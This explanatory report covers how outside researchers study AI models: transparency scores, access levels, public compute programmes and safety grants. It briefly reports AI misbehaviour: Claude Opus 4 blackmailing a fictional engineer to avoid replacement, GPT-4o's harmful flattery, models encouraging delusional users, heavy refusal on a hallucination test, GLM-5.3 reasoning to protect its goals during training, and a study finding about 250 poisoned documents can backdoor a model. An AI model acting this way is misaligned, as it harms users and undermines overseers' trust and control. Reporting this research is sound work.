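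The timing fits, because ITdaily traces DeepMind's change of course to its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. But papers also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities don't have product lawyers review their professors' papers. They also probably didn't lose interest in language models in 2024, when the three main machine learning conferences accepted about a third more papers than the year before. The database may have been slow to add recent work. If so, some of DeepMind's decline is also an error in the data, and only the amount by which DeepMind's decline exceeded the universities' could be a sign of secrecy. Strauss and colleagues show the trends in a chart but do not calculate that difference.

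Counting a company's public papers cannot show how many papers it blocked or what they contained. Companies could easily publish the number of papers their reviewers approved, delayed and refused each year.

### How much companies disclose about their models

Companies can also publish many papers while revealing little about the models they sell. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, the software that controls how a model learns. Without this code and the training data, outsiders can't repeat the training to find out which step caused a fault. Developers probably withhold the code more for commercial reasons than to hide dangers, since even those with nothing to hide would not want to give rivals their methods.

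The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 indicators and give it one point for each one it meets. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data sources, labour and the amount of compute), the model itself (including its abilities and risks) and what happens after release (such as who uses it and what effects it has). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

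Companies may not have become that much more secretive in a year. For the 2025 edition the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages cover different companies and different indicators. Comparing companies within a single year is more useful. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build frontier models and so has less to lose from disclosure.

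A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe, or that what the company disclosed is true. A company could earn points for describing its tests in detail even if the tests were poor. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and how people use their models. Outsiders need information about use to study harm.

### One question at three levels of access

The kind of access researchers have determines which parts of a question they can answer. For example, a researcher might ask whether a chatbot flatters its users in ways that harm them. If a user writes that they feel so well that they have decided to stop taking their heart medication, a flattering chatbot would congratulate them instead of urging them to call their doctor first.

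A researcher with only the public interface can send this message hundreds of times in different wordings and count the bad replies. They can also submit the same weak essay twice, once as their own work and once as a stranger's, to see whether the chatbot gives kinder feedback when the essay is the user's. These tests cost little money and work on closed models.

Outside researchers can still reach the wrong conclusion about the product that people use. They often test a model through the company's interface for software developers, which lets them automate the work. Strauss and colleagues point out that this version may lack many of the safeguards and adjustments in the consumer app. A company can also change or withdraw a model during a study. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to that model and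 a restricted sister model. Anthropic responded by turning off both for everyone, Sherwood News reports. Any study still using either model would have had to stop.

With open weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the model that nobody else can alter or withdraw, and can look for the cause of the flattery. One method is to compare the activity inside the network when the model flatters someone and when it doesn't, then strengthen or weaken the pattern that differs. If the flattery increases and decreases with the pattern, the pattern is probably part of the cause. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in 2025 with small open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta.

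Some developers also release the model as it was before training on human feedback. Outsiders can compare the two versions to test whether that training made the flattery worse. There is good reason to suspect it did. In research that Strauss and colleagues summarise, people sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the flattering answer higher.

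But neither the interface nor the weights can show how often real users get into danger. A rough estimate of the number of harmful replies a day is

$$H = N \times s \times f$$

where *N* is the number of conversations a day, *s* is the share in which a user proposes something dangerous, and *f* is the share of those in which the chatbot encourages it. Suppose that public tests put *f* at 5% and that the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. If one conversation in 100,000 is of the dangerous kind, the chatbot gives 50 harmful replies a day. If it is one in 1,000, the chatbot gives 5,000. An outsider can measure *f* quite well and still be wrong about the harm by a factor of 100, because *s* is in the company's usage records.

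Usage records might also show the company that the user came back a week later feeling ill, or that people who received more flattery used the chatbot more. The company can also give a less flattering version to some users at random and compare them with the rest, which is the best way to find out what the flattery causes.

But companies can misread this evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small trial suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. Users' approval was a poor test for flattery because people tend to enjoy being flattered.

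Outsiders have tried other ways to get usage records. WildChat, a public collection, contains a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use. These people may not be typical, and someone in a crisis might choose a more private chatbot. Anthropic's Clio tool sorts conversations by subject while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the customers of other businesses that build products on Claude. They also say that academics who work with companies usually get very limited data and need the company's approval to publish. Several proposals would give independent researchers access to usage records on better terms, with legal protection.

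Some of these partnerships produce findings that are awkward for the company. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies, an automated analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations and a four-week experiment with about 1,000 people. In the experiment, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Even so, this is close to the kind of finding that critics would not expect a company to publish about its loyal customers.

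Even complete usage records would not show whether the user with the heart condition stopped taking the pills. To learn that, someone would have to ask the user or see their medical records, and universities have more experience than chatbot companies doing this kind of research ethically.

### What companies hold back for safety, and what they share

Some findings should stay private, at least for a while. If a researcher discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing it would immediately help attackers. Security researchers usually tell the developer about such a flaw first and publish later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a problem. By that standard, a six-month embargo on a dangerous flaw would be long but not outrageous. If nobody can fix the flaw, as with an open-weight model that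 people have already downloaded, there may be a case for never publishing the details.

This argument doesn't justify suppressing an unflattering comparison with a rival, because attackers can't use one. It also rarely justifies complete silence. A company can say that it found a serious weakness, how common it was and whether a repair worked, without publishing the prompt that exposed the weakness.

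Companies also voluntarily publish a good deal about the dangers of AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. In one test it describes, the model learned that a fictional engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him. Anthropic published this result on the day it launched the model, which few companies in other industries would do.

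A long system card can still be hard to check. The company chooses the tests and decides which examples to print, and readers normally can't see all the transcripts or run the tests themselves. The company also chooses when to publish. In the spring of 2025, people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before Google published its card, so they couldn't use the card to decide whether to start.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a stronger kind of check. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3. Some models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, at first resisted simulated users who seemed delusional but later encouraged them. OpenAI found that Claude models refused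 to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own reasoning models answered more and got more wrong.

A rival has the skills to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it may go easy on the other company because its own models will be tested in return. Either company could have refused the exchange. The exchange covered only released models, so other researchers could have done some of the work, though not with the safeguards off.

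### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Researchers who can't inspect the inside of a closed model can study an open-weight one instead. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. University groups can therefore use good open-weight models to study many abilities that were new in closed models only a few months earlier.

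In October 2026, for example, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Findings like this depend on reading the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Open-weight models usually show all of this text, whereas the leading American companies tend to show users only a summary.

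Apollo's result is good evidence that today's training methods can produce this kind of reasoning, but we can't infer from it how often GPT or Claude models reason the same way. Raschka's three-month gap is in benchmark scores, and models with similar scores can behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different data and rewarded different answers. The GPT-4o update made the model much more flattering without changing its capabilities much. A study of Kimi could therefore test a fix for flattery, but someone would still have to check whether it worked on ChatGPT.

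Open-weight models are an even poorer guide to models that companies have not released. Raschka compared them with public models, and the companies' strongest models may be well ahead of those. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Companies may also use their models differently internally, and studying a downloaded model would not show what an unreleased one did on a company's own servers. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI research fellows, told Fortune that companies had often not applied safeguards to the models they ran internally.

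Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K2, a 2025 model in the same series, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes, and a standard H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A university laboratory would need at least 13 of these chips just to load the model, and more to experiment on it.

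## Would publicly funded computing power restore the balance?

A government can lend a university the chips it lacks. UKRI's notice *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers each successful project up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, free of charge. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the maximum is slightly more than the 9,400 or so GPU-hours that thirteen chips use in a month. UKRI is the UK's main research funder, and the offer is open to UK researchers who have never used a supercomputer.

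Publicly funded computing power could help academics check companies' findings and study questions that companies ignore. The benefit depends on how much computing time governments supply and what recipients do with it.

### How a public programme hands out computing time

Usually a government buys a supercomputer, or collects donated computing time from companies, and researchers apply for a share. The winners get an account and a quota of GPU-hours. They seldom get money, so they usually can't use the award to hire anyone.

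The UK's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. That is about two months of the whole machine's time. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The maximum would keep 160 chips running continuously for a year.

Applicants each reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and those who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. The organisers arranged the groups so that marking down a rival could not improve the reviewer's own chances. They then sorted the proposals into three tiers, gave computing time to the top tier first and drew lots when too few hours were left for all the good proposals. With a lottery, reviewers don't have to invent fine distinctions between good proposals. But the criteria included previous use of GPUs, which favours applicants who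 already have them.

Researchers who win computing time may also be unable to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics AI models, credits or compute, six of them run by AI companies. Seven of the ten reported neither whether recipients had used their awards nor what came of them. Lavinda, a chemist, had received a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team and asked the university's IT department for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is one researcher's experience over a short period, but a programme that counts only awards would record it as a success.

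### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, as President Biden had required in an executive order. Researchers who want a large allocation submit a three-page proposal, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025), and teachers can apply separately for their classes. The available systems have included several unusual kinds of chip, so researchers with software written for Nvidia's GPUs may have to adapt it.

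The pilot was small by company standards. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, estimated that the pilot's computers were equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. AI projects could use them for only about 3.3 million hours in total. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, once, but not enough to train GPT-4.

Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to *One Year In*, an account by OpenMined, one of the pilot's partners. That is about 30 times CSET's figure for the hours available, though the figures may cover different periods, and CSET's combines hours on single chips with hours on whole machines. Requests were also free, so some applicants probably asked for more than they needed.

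By September 2026 the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre and gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre's staff will build a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. NSF says these organisations have included more than 25 private partners.

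The $35 million pays for organisation rather than a large new supercomputer. Even if the centre spent all of it on H100s, at about $30,000 each, it could buy fewer than 1,200. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the whole resource, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* called even that modest compared with what companies spend.

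The resource's legal basis was also weak. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) criticised Congress for neither fully authorising nor fully funding it. NSF has since kept it running beyond the pilot's planned two years, and the five-year award gives it some stability. But NSF's announcement of the centre mentions no new law, and a future government could cut a programme that depends on an agency's budget more easily than one established by statute.

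### The UK's AI Research Resource

Britain spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which bought two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and the smaller Dawn at the University of Cambridge. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide, reports that Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. The government now lists another Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn.

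*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the first official evaluation of the resource, which the consultants London Economics carried out for the government. They called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a public project. Researchers at 43 universities had used the resource for 414 projects. A large majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two fifths said the resource had led to new innovations, products or services.

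These results are encouraging for a new programme, but people who have just received free computing time are likely to praise it. The survey also can't show what they would have done without it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The 2026 call makes this possible because it used a lottery to choose between some proposals of similar quality.

London Economics found that capacity met demand in the period it studied, though there were signs of strain by the end. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could satisfy. Both findings can be true if demand grew quickly after the machine opened fully in July 2025. In its first year, Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users.

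A companion report put the return on Britain's AI compute spending at £6 for every £1. That figure measures economic benefit, so it is little help in judging whether the money produced research that companies would have neglected.

The government has promised to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030 and has pledged more than £1 billion for it. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that pace continued for five years, the stock would grow about 390-fold, and the resource's share of it would shrink to about a twentieth of what it was. In the world rankings of supercomputers, Isambard-AI has already fallen from 11th to 15th in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

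Estimates of how much computing power Britain needs are not much help. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that UK users already want 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. Supplying 33 billion hours would keep almost 3.8 million H100s busy for a year, more than a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year. Either the first estimate is far too high or the 15% measures something other than hours.

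### Europe, New York and California

The European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. Each offers computing time on a publicly funded supercomputer, along with training and advice, and start-ups and small businesses are among the main intended users. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be the first public projects on the scale of a big company's cluster.

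New York's Empire AI, which began in 2024 with more than $400 million of public and private money, serves a group of universities and research institutes in the state. California's CalCompute was still mostly a plan in its first year. A 2025 law set up a group to design a public computing cluster and gave it until January 2027 to report, but building the cluster depends on money from the legislature. Unusually, the law lists safe and ethical AI among the cluster's purposes.

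### How far public compute is from the frontier

In 2024 xAI built a training cluster with 100,000 H100s, and companies have since built larger ones. The table compares several academic and public resources with a cluster of that size.

| Resource | Chips | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn, Cambridge | 1,024 Intel GPUs | 1.0% |
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 Nvidia GPUs of several types | 1.1% |
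| NAIRR pilot | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s | 5% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | 5.4% |

These percentages are rough because chips differ in speed. An A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, does more than four times as many calculations a second as an RTX 3090, a desktop chip, and an H100 is faster still.

Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, which it got through a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Priscilla Chan. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), the university may spend about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size. The institute's co-director, Bernardo Sabatini, called demand for computing power at Harvard "essentially infinite".

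No public programme of this size will let universities train frontier models, and dividing the computing time among many users widens the gap with companies. The Kempner Institute normally limits each person to 16 GPUs at once. Isambard-AI's 1,000 projects could have had at most about 48,000 GPU-hours each on average, equal to five or six chips running for a year. A company can use tens of thousands of chips on one model.

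### What the money would change

Most academic work doesn't need a frontier cluster. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on large, general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, although a few huge projects pulled the average up to 46. Academics led 4,851 papers and company researchers led 1,425.

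But four GPUs may be what researchers have rather than what they need, because a study of published papers leaves out projects that people gave up on when they couldn't get the chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a chip to become free, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. An older survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that 62% of researchers who work on language had access to fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 of the 229 respondents had access to about 86% of all the GPUs reported.

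Many papers also understate the compute behind them. Hao and colleagues could compare the GPU use reported in 140 papers with what the first authors told them, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than they reported. Some had left out failed or minor experiments.

Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce papers that were cited more, though they accept that reputation and contacts may explain some of this. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that, at a leading conference in 2021, teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. They also found that academics working without companies wrote a smaller share of the papers in fields where abstracts mentioned compute more often. Academics may avoid expensive topics, or companies may choose them for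 commercial reasons.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated which models academics could train by timing short stretches of training on different chips and calculating how long a full run would take. They tried many combinations of methods for saving time and memory. Pythia, a family of open models from the non-profit EleutherAI, comes in a good range of sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Days on 4 A100s | Days on 8 A100s | Days on 8 H100s |
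|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The original developers of Pythia-1B used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues needed only four GPUs for 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, to train the same model. Without their methods, the same four GPUs would have taken 41 days, so better software can replace some of the missing hardware.

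Training the largest of these models on H100s takes about 6,100 GPU-hours. The UK's entry-level award would cover that once, and the largest award in its 2026 call would cover it more than 200 times. With the largest award, a group that has only four chips could train the same model repeatedly, changing one thing each time, which is the surest way to find out what causes a behaviour.

Researchers often skip experiments like this because of the cost, which can lead the whole field to the wrong conclusion. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. People at first credited its success mostly to the goal its developers trained it towards. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that this goal mattered less than they had thought.

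### How much of the time goes to safety?

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend reserving public compute for research that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpretability, safety, models for neglected tropical diseases, and risky ideas that could lead to new kinds of AI. Neither the US nor the UK programme appears to publish the share of its hours that goes to safety, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they follow this advice.

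The US pilot began with a focus close to AI safety. MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot* reports that the first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists the safety of language models among the winning topics. The resource's aims have since broadened to include faster scientific discovery and a larger AI workforce, though they still include interpretability, security and trust.

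Safety is a lower priority in the UK's calls. The 2026 open access call prioritised AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Another call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, favoured fundamental AI research, biology, materials and defence. A safety researcher could perhaps apply under fundamental research, but would be competing with robotics researchers.

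Safety researchers do get time on Isambard-AI by other routes. Two of the ten projects in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) are about AI security, and both involved the government's AI Security Institute. In one, Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch on text that included invented stories about AI. Models trained on examples of deceptive, power-seeking AI behaved worse, while examples of well-behaved AI improved behaviour even when they made up only 0.1% of the text. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

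In the other project, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant in a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness the attacker can use later. About 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes, although researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more.

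Both projects required control over what a model read during training, which is impossible with a finished model, so they are good examples of what public compute can add. But two out of ten can't be used to estimate safety's share, because the university picked the projects to show off its machine. Counting projects can also mislead because their sizes vary so much. In the same list, a dementia model from the company Prima Mente received a million GPU-hours, while a project on financial forecasting used 50,000.

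### Does the money go back to the same companies?

The AI Now Institute has argued that public compute schemes can pay the same cloud companies whose power they are supposed to balance. This is a fair criticism of schemes that rent computing power. A Brookings article recommends cloud computing for academics and start-ups, and its disclosures show that Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, helps fund the MIT project behind it. Nothing suggests that this influenced the advice, but Microsoft would gain if governments followed it.

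Renting can also be poor value. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Paying for electricity and staff would probably narrow the gap, but buying will usually be better value for a university that keeps its chips busy.

A government that buys its own machine avoids the cloud companies but not the chip makers. *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia among the UK resource's partners, but not Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The listed suppliers also gain from the growth of AI, but they have less reason than a chatbot company to care whether academics find fault with chatbots. The objection is therefore much weaker when the government owns the machine.

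The US pilot depends more on gifts. One cloud company promised it a million H100-hours, according to Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Donors get publicity and future customers, and they can stop giving. Academics who rely on donated computing time may also hesitate to criticise the donor. Abdalla and Abdalla raise a similar concern about company grants.

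### Shortages of staff and data

A large award is of little use to a group that can't run the machine. Spreading training across hundreds of chips takes specialised engineering, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams. The UK calls provide no money for engineers. By contrast, the $150 million reportedly set aside for computing from the Zuckerberg and Chan gift to Harvard also covers 15 years of engineers' salaries. Brookings suggests paying leading researchers more to stay at universities, as the Canada Research Chairs programme does, and admitting more skilled immigrants.

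Researchers using public compute also can't answer questions that depend on companies' usage records. For some other questions, public institutions have the better data. Prima Mente works with 20 NHS trusts, and British ownership of Isambard-AI mattered because the patient data were sensitive. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) recommends federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. An attacker can sometimes work out details of the records from those changes, so the method needs further protection. Klosowski has an interest in the technology's success because of running a project that works on it, but the method suits rare diseases, where one hospital has too few patients.

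### Would academics just make AI more capable?

Nothing stops academics from using public compute to make AI more powerful. Almost half of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied were mainly about new algorithms. Some of this work would help safety researchers too, but most researchers who design a better training method want the model to perform better.

The British government would not regard this as misuse, because it built its computing resource to support economic growth as well as science. Start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Much of this research may still benefit the public, even if it does not make AI safer. A blood test for dementia or a Welsh-language model, for example, could help many people.

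Academics are unlikely to speed up the race to more powerful AI while their machines are a twentieth the size of a company's cluster, though a new method could still spread quickly, as the transformer did. A more likely problem is that popular scientific projects will use up computing hours that safety researchers could have had, since every call for applications to use Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed.

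### Cheaper AI and automated research

Falling prices help universities. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a university's budget is *G* times smaller than a company's, and both budgets stay the same, the university can afford the same score after

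$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln 13} \text{ years}$$

The wait is about 1.8 years for a budget 100 times smaller and 2.7 years for one 1,000 times smaller, so a large difference in money means a fairly short wait. But if the company's budget also grew 3.3-fold a year while the university's stayed flat, the wait would lengthen by about four months every year.

The estimate covers the cost of getting answers from a model, but not of training one or examining its internals. It is most useful for tests of behaviour, where a researcher may need to ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times. Even a short delay can matter if a company is already using the dangerous model.

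Automated research could help companies more than universities. So far, universities have been able to make up for some of their shortage of chips with good students. If AI agents can do a researcher's work, the organizations with the most chips can also have the most researchers.

Suppose a university group has 10 people and 8 GPUs, and a company has 100 people and 10,000 GPUs, so the company has 10 times as many researchers. Now suppose that an agent running on one GPU can do one person's work, and that each side gives half of its GPUs to agents. The university would then have the equivalent of 14 researchers and the company 5,100, or about 364 times as many. Real agents would differ from people, and 5,000 of them would often repeat one another's work or wait for GPUs to run their experiments, but the company's advantage would still grow to far more than 10 to 1.

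Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence from a new Epoch AI test that AI cannot yet fully automate AI R&D. But partial automation already matters. METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 to help from AI.

Agents could also ease the shortage of engineers at universities by setting up and repairing large training runs. A small group with a public award might then manage an experiment that now takes a specialist team. The GPU-hours that governments give out would in effect supply research labour as well as computing power, so it would matter even more which groups received them.

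## Grants, access rights and spending rules aimed at safety research

Programmes that offer time on public supercomputers mostly let applicants choose the topic, so a safety researcher may lose a place to someone studying fusion. Some newer measures target safety research directly. Grants can fund work that earns nobody a profit. Access rights can let researchers see usage records that only companies hold, and spending rules would change how companies use their own chips.

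### Grants for work without a customer

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, about a ninth of what Britain spent on the first stage of its public computing resource. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

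The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. They can pay salaries, unlike an award of GPU-hours. Winners can also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models, and advice from the institute's scientists.

Some of the money funded research that companies have little reason to do. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is designing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components exchange messages in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own. Delaney and colleagues had expected this kind of safety-by-design work to stay neglected. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what it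 should remember or forget.

A smaller programme deals more directly with problems from AI already in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for protecting systems such as financial markets and hospitals from the risks of AI.

In the United States, NSF started earlier, with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million, for systems with safety claims that researchers could support with mathematical proof or rigorous tests. NSF refused proposals in which safety was mainly a by-product of better performance on standard tasks, which kept out researchers who wanted to present accuracy improvements as safety work. But it also excluded work on defending AI systems against attackers, which many people would count as safety research.

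NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the programme's first round. A Princeton team worked on a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when the robot is about to do something dangerous, and a University of Virginia team looked for rare traffic situations that make self-driving software fail. Only two of the 11 project descriptions, from Harvard and from a team at UCLA and the University of Illinois, clearly concern AI that generates text or other content. The programme paid for basic safety research, but much of it dealt with different systems from those that now cause the most worry.

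Neither programme has become a steady source of money. The British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme as archived. A professor needs about five years of funding for each doctoral student, so a single round of grants may attract established researchers for a while without persuading anyone to build a research group.

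The newest US programme is AI Forge, which NSF runs with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (formerly ARPA, which funded much early AI research). Its organisers argue that many problems important to national security "remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications". They list 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and plan to revise the list every six months. In late August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

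### Does company money bring the dependence back?

AI companies help fund some of the grants that are supposed to make researchers independent of them. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers.

This arrangement is much safer than a direct grant from a company to a professor. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that had already passed review. Applicants in that round had no particular reason to please OpenAI, because it joined late and was one of many funders.

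The risk is greater for later rounds. A fund that could lose a fifth of its money if one company left might avoid projects that would embarrass that company, even if nobody asked it to. Companies could reduce this risk by paying for several years in advance.

Some of the project's advisers also have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; a scientist at Google DeepMind; and Bengio, whose non-profit won a grant. The institute says that reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and does not mention the advisers in that role. These ties are therefore not evidence of favouritism, but they are a good reason to publish who took part in each decision.

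NSF had a stricter rule. It barred employees of its partners, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Good Ventures foundation, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. But the programme still relied on Open Philanthropy, the dominant private funder of AI safety, for $5 million, a quarter of its planned budget. AI Forge gives companies a larger role. Academics may gain access to chips and models through it, but frontier AI companies helped to choose its research challenges, and industry representatives will belong to the forum that funds and guides the university projects.

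Company money may also affect who studies which topics. OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, and says that companies are in a unique position to do research that needs frontier models. This is a sensible way to diversify research, but it would also leave research on OpenAI's own products mostly to OpenAI. A grant for alignment theory, for example, doesn't help a psychologist study whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

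### Rights to see usage data

That psychologist needs records more than money. Strauss and colleagues propose requiring companies with high-risk AI products to supply three continuous streams of data. The first would record events, such as users' requests and the system's responses, with privacy protections. The second would trace the steps the system took, and the third would describe the model, including its version, training methods and known limitations. Researchers could then connect changes in the system's behaviour to changes in the model.

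Different people would see different amounts.

| Who | What they could see | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Verified academics | Limited samples | Proof of who they are |
| Accredited auditors | More detailed records | A confidentiality agreement |
| Regulators | Whatever they demand | Legal powers similar to a subpoena |

The privacy problem is serious because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Removing names is not enough to protect them. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users under code numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

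Strauss and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In a common version, the average error in a count is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

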